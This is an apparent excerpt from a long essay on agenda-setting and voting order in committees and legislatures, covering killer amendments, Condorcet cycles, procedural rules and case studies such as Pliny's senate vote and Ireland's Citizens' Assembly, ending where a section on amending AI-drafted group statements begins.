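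Another case concerned a bill to build a civic centre in Washington named after Eisenhower. In 1974 the House voted by 276 to 69 to hold a local advisory referendum on building it, then rejected the bill by 211 to 138. One member accused some supporters of the referendum of trying to kill the project. If members voted sincerely, the referendum could have defeated the bill only if at least 37 of the 69 members who opposed the referendum turned against the bill because of it. This is possible, but the referendum's sponsor chaired the committee responsible for the District of Columbia, and Finocchiaro and Jenkins think he was unlikely to have wanted to kill the bill.

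They found a more unusual tactic in the 1982 budget debate, when the House considered several complete alternatives to the original resolution. The Republican version seemed likely to win, but Democrats amended it to move money from defence to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and the amended version failed. The majority party used the amendment against a rival proposal, which is outside the usual definition of a killer amendment but exploits the same weakness.

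### What the recorded votes leave out

A search of recorded votes finds only amendments that reached the floor. If leaders expect a killer amendment to succeed, they may never bring the bill to a vote, or they may offer the amendment's sponsor something in return for dropping it. In either case, the threat changes the outcome but doesn't appear in the voting data. Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge this limitation, which means their five cases don't show how much influence the tactic has overall.

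The search would also have missed bills that died without a final vote, as the 1957 school bill did, even if an amendment had killed them. Earlier cases are especially easy to miss. Until the early 1970s, the House did not record individual votes in the Committee of the Whole, where it considers most amendments, so members could defeat a killer amendment there without going on record. When recorded votes became easier to demand, the number of amendments rose sharply, as did the opportunities to force members into votes they would find hard to explain to their constituents.

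All the likely killers that Finocchiaro and Jenkins found date from before the mid-1980s, and the two researchers suggest a connection with the special rules that House leaders have since used to tighten their control over amendments. *Interbranch Warfare*, a study of amendments in both chambers, explains that these rules can limit the number and content of the amendments members may propose. Members of both parties have complained about how often leaders now use them. A special rule can keep a killer amendment off the floor, but it also lets leaders exclude an amendment that a majority wants.

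The Senate has no comparable tool, and senators propose many more amendments than they used to. Finocchiaro and Jenkins recommended searching for killer amendments there next. They also suggested studying motions to send a bill back to committee with instructions, which the minority party in the House can use to much the same effect as an amendment. More recent research has a broader scope. *The best system is to have one party govern and the other party watch*, which combines House amendment votes with whip counts, finds that the minority party gets most of its influence over legislation at the amendment stage. A search for killer amendments would not count an amendment that wins a concession without defeating the bill.

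## How often do real groups leave room for manipulation?

A Condorcet winner wins under the amendment procedure whatever the order of the votes. The share of real groups without a Condorcet winner is therefore a rough guide to how often the order can change the result. Researchers used to argue mostly over individual cases, but they can now count Condorcet winners in thousands of ranked ballots.

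### Riker against Mackie

William Riker, whose account of the Powell amendment other scholars have disputed, concluded from the theory in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that some voting results owe as much to the method as to what people want. He added that "usually we never know for sure just when". *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014) explains his argument that every voting method violates some reasonable standard of fairness, and that different methods can choose different winners from the same rankings. When majority preferences form a cycle, the result depends on how many votes the group takes and in what order.

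In one of his examples, scientists had ranked possible trajectories for a spacecraft. Two voting methods picked one set of trajectories, two others picked another, and a simple count of first choices would have picked a third.

Riker also argued that cycles seem so rare because groups seldom vote on every pair of options, so a cycle can go unnoticed. When the tenants vote on the courtyard in the order X, Y, Z, the shed looks like a clear winner because they never vote between it and the garden, which would have beaten it.

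Romania's 2009 presidential election may have involved a real majority cycle. Traian Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană in the run-off by 50.33 to 49.66 per cent. Campaign polls indicated that Crin Antonescu, who had lost in the first round, would have beaten Băsescu but lost to Geoană. According to Kurrild-Klitgaard, Warren Smith analysed these polls and put the chance of at least one cycle above 99 per cent. Smith allowed for sample size, but opinion can also shift during a campaign.

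Riker's view "approached the status of orthodoxy" in political science, as Mackie later recalled. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie reviewed every serious published example of a cycle and judged almost all of them mistaken. The problem, as in the Powell dispute, is usually that the votes don't show members' full rankings, so someone has to infer them, and a different guess can make the cycle disappear. In the chapter *New dimensions*, Mackie adds that democratic politics is mostly stable and that Riker himself changed his position. In 1958 Riker thought cycles were common but rarely detected, but he later accepted that cycles nobody had contrived were quite rare.

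This concession makes Riker's position easier to defend. If politicians create cycles on purpose when they are about to lose, an average over all decisions will understate the danger in the ones that matter most. But killer amendments are a way to create such cycles, and the search of House votes found very few that were likely to have succeeded.

Stable decisions don't rule out manipulation. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, points out that "cycle" can mean two things. A group may actually adopt one policy after another until it returns to the first, or its majority preferences may form a loop even if it never votes again. The theorems concern only the loop in preferences. Mackie cites laboratory groups that reached stable decisions, but the experimenters had deliberately given those groups preferences without a Condorcet winner, so the loop was there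 even though the groups settled on an outcome. A committee that adopts the chair's favourite and then stops voting also looks stable.

### What the ballots show

The usual benchmark for how often cycles occur assumes that every voter picks a ranking at random. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 (6 × 6 × 6) possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6 per cent. The figure rises to about 8.8 per cent for a very large electorate. The number of options matters more than the number of voters. In simulations with 25 voters, cycles occur in 8.4 per cent of cases with three options, 24.2 per cent with five and 47.5 per cent with ten. Real voters don't choose their rankings at random, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

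Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed the real cases that researchers had examined. Of 265 elections, 25 (9.4 per cent) had a cycle. This rate is probably too high, since a researcher who finds a cycle has more reason to publish. Van Deemen considered the question unsettled.

Much larger collections of elections have since become available. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) and *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) report how many elections in several of these collections had no Condorcet winner.

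| Ballots | Number of elections or polls | Without a Condorcet winner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online polls, Condorcet Internet Voting Service | 22,309 | 26.4% | Todd and Volić |
| Online polls, Stable Voting website | 974 | 21.0% | Ding and colleagues |
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 0.4% | Todd and Volić |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1.3% | Todd and Volić |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0% | Todd and Volić |

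The online polls come from websites where anyone can ask a group to rank some options. They resemble committee decisions more than public elections do, because the groups are small and the lists of options are often long. The Stable Voting polls averaged about nine voters, compared with roughly 70,000 in the US elections.

The number of voters seems to explain much of the gap. In 2024, Andrew Myers, who runs the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, analysed 10,354 of its non-political polls. He found cycles in 17 per cent of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300.

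Ties can also leave a group without a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise votes. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which covers a mixed collection of "elections" that includes sports results, 86 per cent had a Condorcet winner. Another 8 per cent had an option that lost to none but tied with at least one, so ties accounted for more than half of the collection's cases without a Condorcet winner.

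The few cycles in large elections tend to depend on narrow margins. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed that order, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. Anyone planning to exploit this cycle would have had to predict the winner of a contest decided by 15 votes.

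Most countries don't use ranked ballots in national elections, but researchers can infer voters' rankings from surveys. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

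To check whether sampling error had hidden other cycles, Barbaro and Kurella redrew each sample 10,000 times. In 232 of the 253 elections, none of the redrawn samples had a cycle. They also cite Desai and Kalandrakis's study of 196 parliamentary elections, which found that most had no party that strictly beat all the others, though every election had at least one party that no other party beat. The evidence that cycles are rare is therefore stronger than the evidence that one party usually beats every rival.

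Mackie's argument is the stronger one for elections. A large electorate choosing from a short list of parties or candidates will almost never have a cycle, but in small groups with long lists, cycles are common enough to give a chair regular opportunities to manipulate the agenda.

### Options that nobody listed

A ballot records preferences only over the options on it. Ingham objects that studies of elections compare a few parties or candidates, whereas a legislature that divides a budget or sets several tax rates has practically unlimited options. Plott's condition implies that, with two or more issues, almost any policy can lose a majority vote to some other policy.

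The tenants' yearly budget shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the ballot lists the existing budget, (3, 2), and each member's favourite: (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5). The existing budget beats each favourite by two votes to one, so someone who collected these ballots would record a Condorcet winner and no cycle. If the chair adds (0.5, 3.5), the list contains a cycle even though the members' preferences haven't changed: (0.5, 3.5) beats the existing budget, which beats (0, 0), which beats (0.5, 3.5).

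Counts of Condorcet winners are therefore most reassuring when the setter can't add options. If she can, and the decision involves several issues, she may be able to create the cycle she needs. She still has to know the members' preferences well enough to find an option that would create it.

### Could a setter have changed the result?

Bredereck and colleagues used 135 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, to compute which options could win under some order if everyone voted sincerely. They included only complete rankings from groups with an odd number of voters, from 5 to 14,081. After setting aside one winner, the table gives the average share of the remaining options that a setter could have made win by choosing the order.

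| Length of the list | Number of groups | Successive procedure | Amendment procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four options | 108 | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Seven or more | 27 | 8.1% | 3.5% |

The zero means that all 108 groups with short lists had a Condorcet winner, so no order could have changed the result under the amendment procedure. Under the successive procedure, a setter could have changed the result in between 17 and 51 of these groups. This range follows from the average of 15.7 per cent, because a setter who can promote at least one other option on a short list can promote at least a third of the other options.

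Bredereck and colleagues conclude that agenda control is typically impossible and recommend that parliaments switch to the amendment procedure. Their figures support the recommendation better than the general conclusion, because under the successive procedure between a sixth and a half of the groups with short lists were open to control. The data also doesn't come from parliaments, where parties write competing proposals with their rivals in mind.

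The setter's calculation is easy under both procedures if she knows everyone's rankings. Under the successive procedure, she builds the order from the back. She puts her favourite last, then places in front of it any option that no majority prefers to everything behind it, and repeats this until the list is complete. If at some step no remaining option qualifies, no order will make her favourite win.

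In the rent example, a chair who wants the large cut (A) can get it by putting the small cut (B) first, the repairs (C) second and A last. C has to come directly before A because C loses to A, while B would beat it. B can go first because only one member prefers it to both A and C.

Under the amendment procedure, her favourite can win if a chain of majority victories leads from it to every other option. With *n* voters and *m* options, finding a suitable order takes a number of steps proportional to *n* × *m*² under the successive procedure and *n* × *m*² + *m*³ under the amendment procedure. For 1,000 voters and ten options, that is on the order of 100,000 steps, which a laptop can finish in well under a second.

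The setter's ignorance of the voters' rankings is a better protection against manipulation. If the setter knows only part of each ranking, it is computationally hard to work out which options could still win under either procedure. Checking whether an option is certain to win remains easy under the successive procedure but is hard under the amendment procedure. These results describe the worst case, so a setter with a short list of options and a good guess about the rankings might still be able to manipulate the outcome.

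### When a Condorcet winner loses

A Condorcet winner is safe only if the procedure counts its support against each rival. The successive procedure can reject it early, as happened with the small rent cut. Instant-runoff voting can also eliminate it early, because it repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes.

Todd and Volić describe two American cases. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll would have beaten each of his four rivals head to head, but Bob Kiss won. In Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first-choice votes of the three candidates, so he was eliminated first and Mary Peltola won. Neither electorate had a cycle at the top. Similarly, the flying club's likely Condorcet winner lost because members voted on groups of fleets.

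A Condorcet winner must also reach the ballot to win. If a committee may vote only on a finished text, an amended version can't win even if a majority prefers it to every alternative. The European Parliament argued about this kind of restriction on 26 March 2019, over its copyright directive. Negotiators had already agreed a text with the member states' governments. Under the Parliament's rules, such a text goes to a single vote first, unless members decide to vote on amendments before it. Opponents wanted to vote on amendments first so they could try to delete an article on platforms' liability for what users upload.

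Members refused to take the amendments first, by 317 votes to 312, and then passed the directive by 348 to 274. Several members said afterwards that a change in the voting order had confused them and they had pressed the wrong button. Three switches from no to yes would have reversed the first vote. About ten members formally recorded that they had meant to vote yes, but such corrections don't change the result.

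If the corrections were honest, a majority wanted to vote on the amendments and lost the chance because of a mistake about the order. But members made the corrections after they knew the result, when they had nothing to lose by making them. The corrections don't prove that anyone planned the confusion. They also can't show that the deletion would have passed, since a member may want a vote on an amendment and still oppose it.

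On 20 June 1991, the German parliament, the Bundestag, chose between Bonn and Berlin in a series of votes. It first rejected, by 489 votes to 147, a compromise that would have moved parliament to Berlin and left the government in Bonn. It then rejected a motion against separating parliament from government, by 340 to 288, and finally chose Berlin over Bonn by 338 to 320.

Berlin beat Bonn head to head in the last vote. The compromise lost the first vote but might still have beaten either city head to head, because supporters of both could still hope for outright victory when they rejected it. Suppose Bonn's 320 supporters would rather have kept the government in Bonn than lost everything. The compromise would then have beaten Berlin if only about ten members from the Berlin side had also preferred it. If they did, and Berlin's supporters preferred the compromise to Bonn, it was the Condorcet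 winner and lost because it was voted on first.

Those second choices are guesses, because members never voted on the compromise against Berlin alone or against Bonn alone. The Bundestag recorded the votes by name, so a researcher such as the economist Wolfgang Leininger, who analysed the decision in *The Fatal Vote* (1993), can follow each member from one vote to the next. But any claim that another order would have changed the result depends on what the researcher assumes about how members would have voted in those two comparisons.

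### Does discussion make cycles rarer?

Discussion might protect a group by changing its members' preferences. If members come to judge the options along a single scale, as the tenants do with the rent demands, their preferences can't form a cycle. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked, because each member likes options less the further they lie to either side of a favourite. Members can still disagree about which option is best, as long as they agree on the scale. Theorists call this shared view of what is at issue a meta-agreement.

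One can measure how close a group is to this state by finding the line that fits the largest share of its members. In the courtyard example, any line fits two of the three tenants. With the options in the order playground, garden, shed, the third tenant doesn't fit because she ranks both ends above the middle. If someone persuaded her to rank the garden above the playground, the garden would become the Condorcet winner.

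List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for this effect in deliberative polls, where a sample of citizens answers questions, learns about an issue and discusses it, then answers again. After deliberation, participants' preferences were closer to single-peaked. This shift was larger on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. They also found that the shift was not just a by-product of people coming to agree on the answer.

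Ingham doubts that such evidence shows a cure for cycles. Members have to agree that only one dimension matters. If they agree that the options differ on two issues, the group still faces the instability of the spatial model. In a related experiment that Ingham examines, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found that deliberation brought preferences closer to a single line. But the participants had a Condorcet winner before they began talking, so there was no cycle to remove.

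*Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007) simulates groups whose majority preferences can cycle. Each voter adjusts their ranking to the majority among others with similar views. If voters respond only to rankings very close to their own, the chance of a cycle doesn't change. Cycles become much rarer if voters respond to a wide enough range of rankings, but part of this drop comes from conformity, since fewer different rankings survive.

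Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated deliberation and found that it tended to bring people closer to single-plateaued preferences, which resemble single-peaked ones but allow a tie among a person's favourites. When participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, however, deliberation tended to create cycles instead of removing them, whether or not the participants reached a meta-agreement.

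The two sets of findings are compatible. Participants in a deliberative poll get balanced information and have agreed to spend time discussing an issue, which probably makes them more open to persuasion than the stubborn voters in Rafiee Rad and Roy's simulation. A committee whose members arrive with fixed positions may be closer to the simulation, so its chair can't assume that a long discussion has made the order of the votes harmless.

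## Which voting rules limit control of the order?

A group that can't be sure of having a Condorcet winner can still limit its chair's control over the order of votes. Parliaments and theorists have proposed several rules for this, each blocking a particular kind of manipulation. Some of these rules conflict with one another.

### Voting on the status quo last

Feld and colleagues point out that if the amendment procedure ends with a vote on the status quo, an agenda setter can do no better than make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of her favourite among the texts that would beat the status quo. This holds even if members look ahead, because nobody has a reason to vote insincerely in the last vote.

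In the budget example, member A moved the tenants from the existing budget, (3, 2), to his own favourite, (0, 0), in two votes. If the rules require the status quo to be voted on last, B and C will reject (0, 0) in the final vote. But A can offer (2.4, 0), which takes 600 euros from the garden and 2,000 from heating. B's squared distance from his favourite falls from 13 to 12.96, so he votes for it. A's falls from 13 to 5.76, while C's rises from 9 to more than 25. The rule ensures that a majority prefers any new budget to the old one, but A still chooses which of the many such budgets the tenants get.

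Announcing a fixed agenda lets members who know each other's preferences plan ahead, but it gives them little protection under the successive procedure. Levine and Plott got the fleet they wanted even though the flying club's agenda was fixed.

### Voting on the extremes first

Many parliaments order proposals by their content. Twelve of the eighteen chambers covered in Rasch's chapter in Döring have a norm of voting on the most extreme proposal first. That norm would have protected the tenants in their rent vote under the successive procedure, because the large cut could win only if the small cut, which was in the middle of the scale, came first.

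Kleiner and Moldovanu, in *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*, show that such an order also removes the incentive to vote insincerely, whatever members believe about each other. They assume that preferences are single-peaked and that members don't know each other's preferences. Each vote must need only a simple majority and must divide the remaining options into groups with no gaps along the scale. Under these conditions, the Condorcet winner wins.

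The rent example shows how a gap can let a voter gain by voting insincerely under the amendment procedure. Suppose the tenants vote first between repairs only (C) and the small cut (B), and the winner meets the large cut (A). If everyone votes sincerely, B wins both votes. But the first tenant, who wants A, can vote for C in the first round, although he likes it least. C then wins with his vote and the second tenant's, and A beats C in the second round. In effect, the first vote was between the groups {C, A} and {B, A}, and {C, A} has a gap because it omits B, which lies between C and A.

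This trick stops working if A meets C first and the winner meets B, because B is then guaranteed a place in the last vote and a majority prefers it to either rival.

The German Bundestag's 2008 votes on stem cell research followed this pattern. Members could ban the research, keep the existing limit of 40 cell lines, allow about 500 lines, or lift the restrictions entirely. Party leaders left them free to vote as individuals. They rejected full liberalisation first, then the ban, and then adopted the 500-line proposal by 346 votes to 228. Kleiner and Moldovanu found that 539 of the 546 members who voted yes or no in all three votes did so in a way that fits sincere voting along the scale. Only four of the eight possible voting patterns fit, so this result is unlikely to be a coincidence. It doesn't prove that members were sincere, because their votes are also the main evidence of their preferences.

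The rule can conflict with voting on the status quo last. In a Swiss decision on pensions for married women, which Senti analysed in 1998, the status quo was at one end of the scale, a radical reform at the other and a moderate reform in between. The cantons' chamber of parliament chose the radical reform over the moderate one by 24 votes to 19, then chose the status quo over the radical reform by 30 to 13. If the same members voted both times, at least 11 of them voted for the radical reform and then against it.

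Nobody with single-peaked preferences would do that sincerely. Opponents of any reform probably used the radical version to defeat the moderate one, much as an opponent of a bill might vote for a killer amendment he dislikes. Senti concluded that the moderate reform was the Condorcet winner. Three votes the other way in the first round would have saved it. So would an order that put the two extremes against each other first, although the status quo would then no longer come last.

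Some bodies can't vote on the extreme options first. The US Supreme Court has to decide whether to hear a case before it can uphold or reverse the lower court's ruling. Refusing to hear the case is often the middle option, because it leaves the ruling in place without making it a binding precedent. Kleiner and Moldovanu cite a study by Caldeira and colleagues, which found that in 1982 the Court defensively turned down 18 cases it would have heard under sincere voting.

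### Who decides what is extreme?

Rasch found that parliaments interpret "most extreme" in many ways. Italy's rules start with the amendment most contrary to the bill, and the Dutch rules start with the one that has the widest implications. The Bundesrat, Germany's second chamber, starts with the proposal that departs furthest from the status quo.

If every option lies on a single scale, these differences matter less than they seem to. The option furthest from the bill is always at one end of the remaining list, and so is the option furthest from the status quo. Under the successive procedure, voting on the furthest option first by either measure therefore leaves no gaps among the remaining options.

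When the options differ in more than one way, it can be unclear which are extreme. The Bundestag also has a custom of voting on extremes first, but in 1991 it began with the proposal to move parliament to Berlin and leave the government in Bonn. This was a compromise on how much each city should get, but a radical proposal on whether to separate parliament from government. Whoever decides which issue counts can therefore decide the order. Kleiner and Moldovanu accept that an ambiguous content rule allows manipulation that a rigid procedural rule could prevent.

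English-speaking legislatures generally use a rigid rule of precedence based on a proposal's form, which *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) contrasts with the continental focus on extremes. Members vote on an amendment to an amendment before the amendment itself, and on the amendment before the bill. The chair does not need to judge a proposal's content, but members can influence its place in the order through the form they give it. According to Rasch, the formal rules in Greece and Portugal refer to the order of submission, which may reward members who time their proposals well.

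*Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees* (Kleiner and Moldovanu, 2021) extends the content rule to some cases in which the options don't fit on one line. Suppose the tenants add a fourth version of their courtyard statement, M, which asks for a little of everything, and each member ranks it just below their favourite. The playground, the garden and the shed still form a cycle, but M beats each of them by two votes to one. The four versions can be drawn as a tree, with M at the centre and the other three at the ends of its branches.

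On such a tree, each vote should split the remaining options into two connected pieces. If the tenants use the successive procedure and vote on the three ends first, each end gets one vote and M wins. If they start with M, it gets no votes, because everyone still hopes for their favourite. The chair can then decide which of the other three versions wins by ordering the remaining votes.

With this method, somebody still has to decide what the tree looks like. The 2021 article discusses a Bundestag decision on eight abortion bills, which differed on time limits, penalties and counselling. Eight options can form 262,144 different trees. Kleiner and Moldovanu look for trees that make the actual agenda valid and fit as many members' votes as possible. A chair can't use such a tree to choose the order in advance, though it can explain how members may have seen the bills.

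### Letting members or chance decide

Rasch found that in most chambers a floor majority can overrule the proposed order. This right is most useful when there is a Condorcet winner. If the chair's order would defeat that option, a majority prefers it to the expected result and has a reason to demand a different order. But members have to notice the problem in time. In Denmark and Iceland, a single member can't propose a new order, so a member who notices must first find allies.

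A group can also draw the order by lot. This takes the decision away from the chair, but the order still affects the result. In the courtyard example, each of the original three versions would have a one-in-three chance of winning under either procedure, which seems a fair way to break a cycle. In the rent example, a random order under the successive procedure would give the tenants the large cut one time in three, although a majority prefers the small one. Voting on the extremes first would never produce the large cut.

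*Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) describes a rule in which a randomly chosen member makes a proposal in each round, and everyone votes between it and the winner of the previous round. The number of rounds is fixed in advance, and only the final winner takes effect.

Suppose the residents of a large building each have a preferred rent cut, and these are spread evenly between 0 and 20 per cent, so the middle resident wants 10. The present cut is zero, and there are two rounds of proposals. The first proposer wants 4 per cent. If she proposes 4, it passes, but the next proposer may want a much larger cut and can win with anything up to 16, which is as far above 10 as 4 is below it. If she proposes 10, it passes and nothing can beat it in the second round. Measured by squared distance from her favourite, her average loss is 57.6 if she proposes 4 and 36 if she proposes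 10. Even a selfish proposer therefore does better by proposing the middle resident's favourite.

Gersbach and Valkanova prove that two rounds are enough for the Condorcet winner to be chosen when opinion is fairly balanced around the middle, and that a few more rounds make this very likely in their other cases. They suggest that a citizens' assembly could vote between proposals drafted by two randomly chosen groups. But their proof covers a single issue and a very large group whose distribution of opinion everyone knows. When a group is dividing benefits, choosing proposers at random may give great power to whoever proposes last, as in the model by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo.

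### Does a larger majority help?

Groups often require more than a simple majority for important decisions. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, tested whether this restrains the chair when voters look ahead and know each other's preferences. In their main model, an option needs a set number of votes to defeat one later on the list; otherwise, the later option survives.

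They prove that the order makes no difference under either procedure exactly when one option can defeat every other by the required majority and none can defeat it. With a simple majority and an odd number of voters, this option is the Condorcet winner. Raising the required majority makes it harder for any option to defeat all the others, and lowering it makes it easier for another option to defeat that one. The chair therefore has no influence in the largest number of cases under a simple majority.

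Once the chair has some influence, a simple majority isn't always the safest rule. Suppose five residents vote on the original three courtyard versions. Two rank the shed first, then the garden, then the playground. Two others rank the garden first, then the playground, then the shed. The fifth ranks the playground first, then the shed, then the garden. If an option needs three votes, the chair can get any of the three versions by choosing the order. If it needs four, she can get the garden or the shed but not the playground. If it needs all five, she can again get any of them.

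Under the unanimity rule, none of these versions can defeat another, so the last one on the list always wins. The chair can therefore get her favourite by putting it last. Barberà and Gerber prove that, under the amendment procedure, unanimity gives a chair at least as much choice as any lower requirement. This is a good reason to fix the status quo as the last option whenever a group requires a large majority, since otherwise the chair decides what happens when members can't agree.

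For groups that require different majorities at different votes, Kleiner and Moldovanu add the condition that the required majority should never fall as proposals move further towards an extreme. Local governments in Nebraska, for instance, can raise property taxes in line with inflation by a simple majority, but need a three-quarters majority for larger increases of up to 5 per cent and a referendum for anything above that.

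Barberà and Gerber find that the successive procedure remains easier to manipulate than the amendment procedure, whatever the required majority. The amendment procedure also never selects an option if every voter prefers the same alternative on the list, whereas in their main model the successive procedure can, unless the group requires unanimity. These results support Bredereck and colleagues' recommendation that parliaments switch to the amendment procedure.

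### A chair who knows nothing about the voters

Keeping their preferences secret doesn't protect members when a committee ranks all its options through votes on pairs. Curello and Sinander proved that the chair doesn't need that information to exploit the order of the votes. A hiring committee, for example, may use such a ranking to decide who gets the next offer if its first choice declines.

The committee ranks the winner of each vote above the loser, and the ranking has to be consistent. If the committee has ranked X above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z without a vote. The chair can use this rule to avoid votes she might lose.

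Suppose the chair of the three tenants prefers the playground (X) to the garden (Y) and the garden to the shed (Z), but doesn't know the members' preferences. She starts with her two least favourite versions, and the garden beats the shed. She then puts the playground against the garden, and the playground wins. The final ranking is X, Y, Z, the same as her own. The shed would have beaten the playground, but the members never vote on that pair.

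If the shed had won the first vote, she would next have held a vote between the playground and the shed, since a win would also have placed the playground above the garden. In general, she uses a method computer scientists call insertion sort. She adds options from her least favourite upwards, comparing each new one with the highest-ranked option so far, then the next highest, until it wins a vote or reaches the bottom.

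Curello and Sinander prove that the chair will have no reason to regret her strategy, however the members vote, if she avoids two mistakes. The first is holding a direct vote on two options when she could still place the one she prefers above the other through an option she ranks between them. The second is holding a vote that, if she lost it, would also push an option she likes below a third one. Even then, her favourite may not finish at the top, because a majority can still vote against it.

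If members vote the same way on a pair whenever it comes up, secrecy protects them less than a rule about the order would. The tenants could insist on voting on all three pairs, which would reveal the cycle, but they would then need another rule to choose a winner.

### One vote on everything

A group can avoid having an order by voting on all the options at once. The Roman senator Pliny the Younger argued for this in a letter from around AD 105. The consul Afranius Dexter had died, and nobody knew whether he had killed himself or members of his household had killed him. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen, former slaves who belonged to the household. Pliny wanted to acquit them, a second senator proposed banishment, and a third proposed death.

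The senators who favored death and those who favored banishment were going to vote together against acquittal. Pliny objected that the two sentences were too different to count as one opinion. In the Roman Letters translation, he imagines three judges, one for each outcome, and asks whether the two who want punishment could fairly combine against the third. He wanted the senators to divide into three groups, with the largest winning.

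Pliny presented this as a matter of logic, but it also favoured his side. Suppose that 40 of 100 senators want acquittal, 35 banishment and 25 death, and that everyone who wants acquittal or death ranks banishment second. Banishment is the Condorcet winner. If the Senate first decides whether to punish the freedmen, punishment wins by 60 votes to 40, and banishment then beats death. If senators instead choose among all three options in a single vote, each voting for their favourite, acquittal wins with 40 votes.

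Pliny got his three-way vote, but the senator who had proposed death withdrew his motion and supported banishment because he saw that acquittal would win if its opponents stayed divided. Pliny never clearly states the result, though banishment probably won. Choosing a single vote over a sequence of votes was itself a way to steer the decision, but senators who looked ahead could resist it.

With ranked ballots, the group can compare every pair of options without deciding which pair comes first. If the count uses all these comparisons, there is no order to control, and members no longer have to abandon their favourite to save a compromise from elimination. But somebody still decides what goes on the ballot, and one extra option can create a cycle. Barberà Sàndez and Gerber, in *Deciding on what to Decide*, study groups whose members decide which issues to put on the agenda. A member may decline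 to propose an issue she would win, for fear that others will respond by adding issues she would lose. Under sequential rules, the chair may even be able to keep some issues from reaching the floor.

### Too many amendments

Letting every member add amendments to the list can limit the chair's control over it, but if amendments are easy to write, a minority can submit more than the group has time to vote on. In September 2015 Roberto Calderoli, an Italian senator from the Northern League, used software to generate more than 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. Voting on them all at one per second, day and night, would have taken the Senate over two and a half years. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, refused to admit them.

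The Senate also has a milder method, nicknamed "the kangaroo" because it jumps over amendments. When many amendments share some wording, the president can put the shared part to a vote, and if it fails, all of them fall. This works well when a program generates amendments by changing only a number or a phrase. It would work less well against a language model that could write thousands of amendments with real differences, because someone would have to judge which ones deserved a vote.

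Grouping can itself be used to control the result. In January 2015, during the Senate's debate on a new electoral law, the governing majority passed an amendment that summarised the bill's main points. Because the Senate had now approved those points, tens of thousands of opposition amendments that contradicted them fell without a vote.

In the British House of Commons, the Speaker selects which amendments the House considers and doesn't have to give reasons. This keeps debates manageable, but it can also change which texts members get to vote on. On 21 February 2024, the Scottish National Party proposed a motion calling for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza. By custom, the Speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, would have selected only the government's amendment. He also selected one from Labour, then the largest opposition party, and placed it first.

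Hoyle said he wanted members to be able to vote on the widest range of options. The government then withdrew from the proceedings, Labour's amendment passed without a recorded vote, and members never voted on the Scottish National Party's original text. Hoyle later apologised. Adding Labour's amendment had removed the original text as an option, because an amendment that passes replaces the text it amends.

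### The Irish ballots

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly faced a similar problem on a smaller scale in April 2017. Its members, chosen at random, had to recommend what to do about the constitutional article that banned abortion in nearly all cases. They voted on the main options in three steps.

| Ballot | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the article unchanged, or not | 87% against keeping it |
| Delete it, or replace or amend it | 56% for replacing or amending it |
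| Set out the rules in the constitution, or explicitly let parliament make them | 57% for letting parliament make them |

Deletion lost to a group of two options, much as acquittal did in the vote that Pliny wanted to prevent, and the assembly never voted directly between deletion and the winning option. The order may have been a good one, though it looks suspicious. The four options fit a scale from least to most change: keep the article, replace it with detailed rules, replace it with a power for parliament, or delete it. The assembly voted on one end first, then on the other, and finally between the two in the middle.

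If members saw the options that way and voted sincerely, the winner was the Condorcet winner, and the results also give an estimate of members' first choices. The 44 per cent who wanted deletion would have preferred a power for parliament to detailed rules, so they would make up most of the 57 per cent in the last ballot. Only about 13 per cent would have ranked the winning option first. Around 30 per cent would have favoured detailed rules, and 13 per cent wanted no change.

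In a single vote on all four options, deletion would then have won with 44 per cent, even though a majority preferred to give parliament an explicit power. These estimates depend on the scale, because nobody asked members for a full ranking. A member who mainly worried about legal uncertainty, for example, might have ranked deletion below detailed rules and still wanted parliament to decide.

In the May 2018 referendum, Irish voters chose, by 66 per cent, to replace the article with a clause letting parliament regulate abortion by law. They could choose only between that clause and the existing article. Deleting the article and writing detailed rules into the constitution had both had supporters in the assembly, but neither option was on the ballot.

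## If participants can amend an AI draft, who controls the votes on the amendments?

When a language model drafts a statement for a group, some members will want to change it. The operator, meaning whoever runs the AI-assisted deliberation and sets its rules, determines how they can do so. Some systems only let members comment on the draft and hope for a better version, while others let them propose their own wording. If members can propose amendments, somebody has to decide which ones get a vote, in what order, and whether to merge any of them.

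### When a critique is only a request

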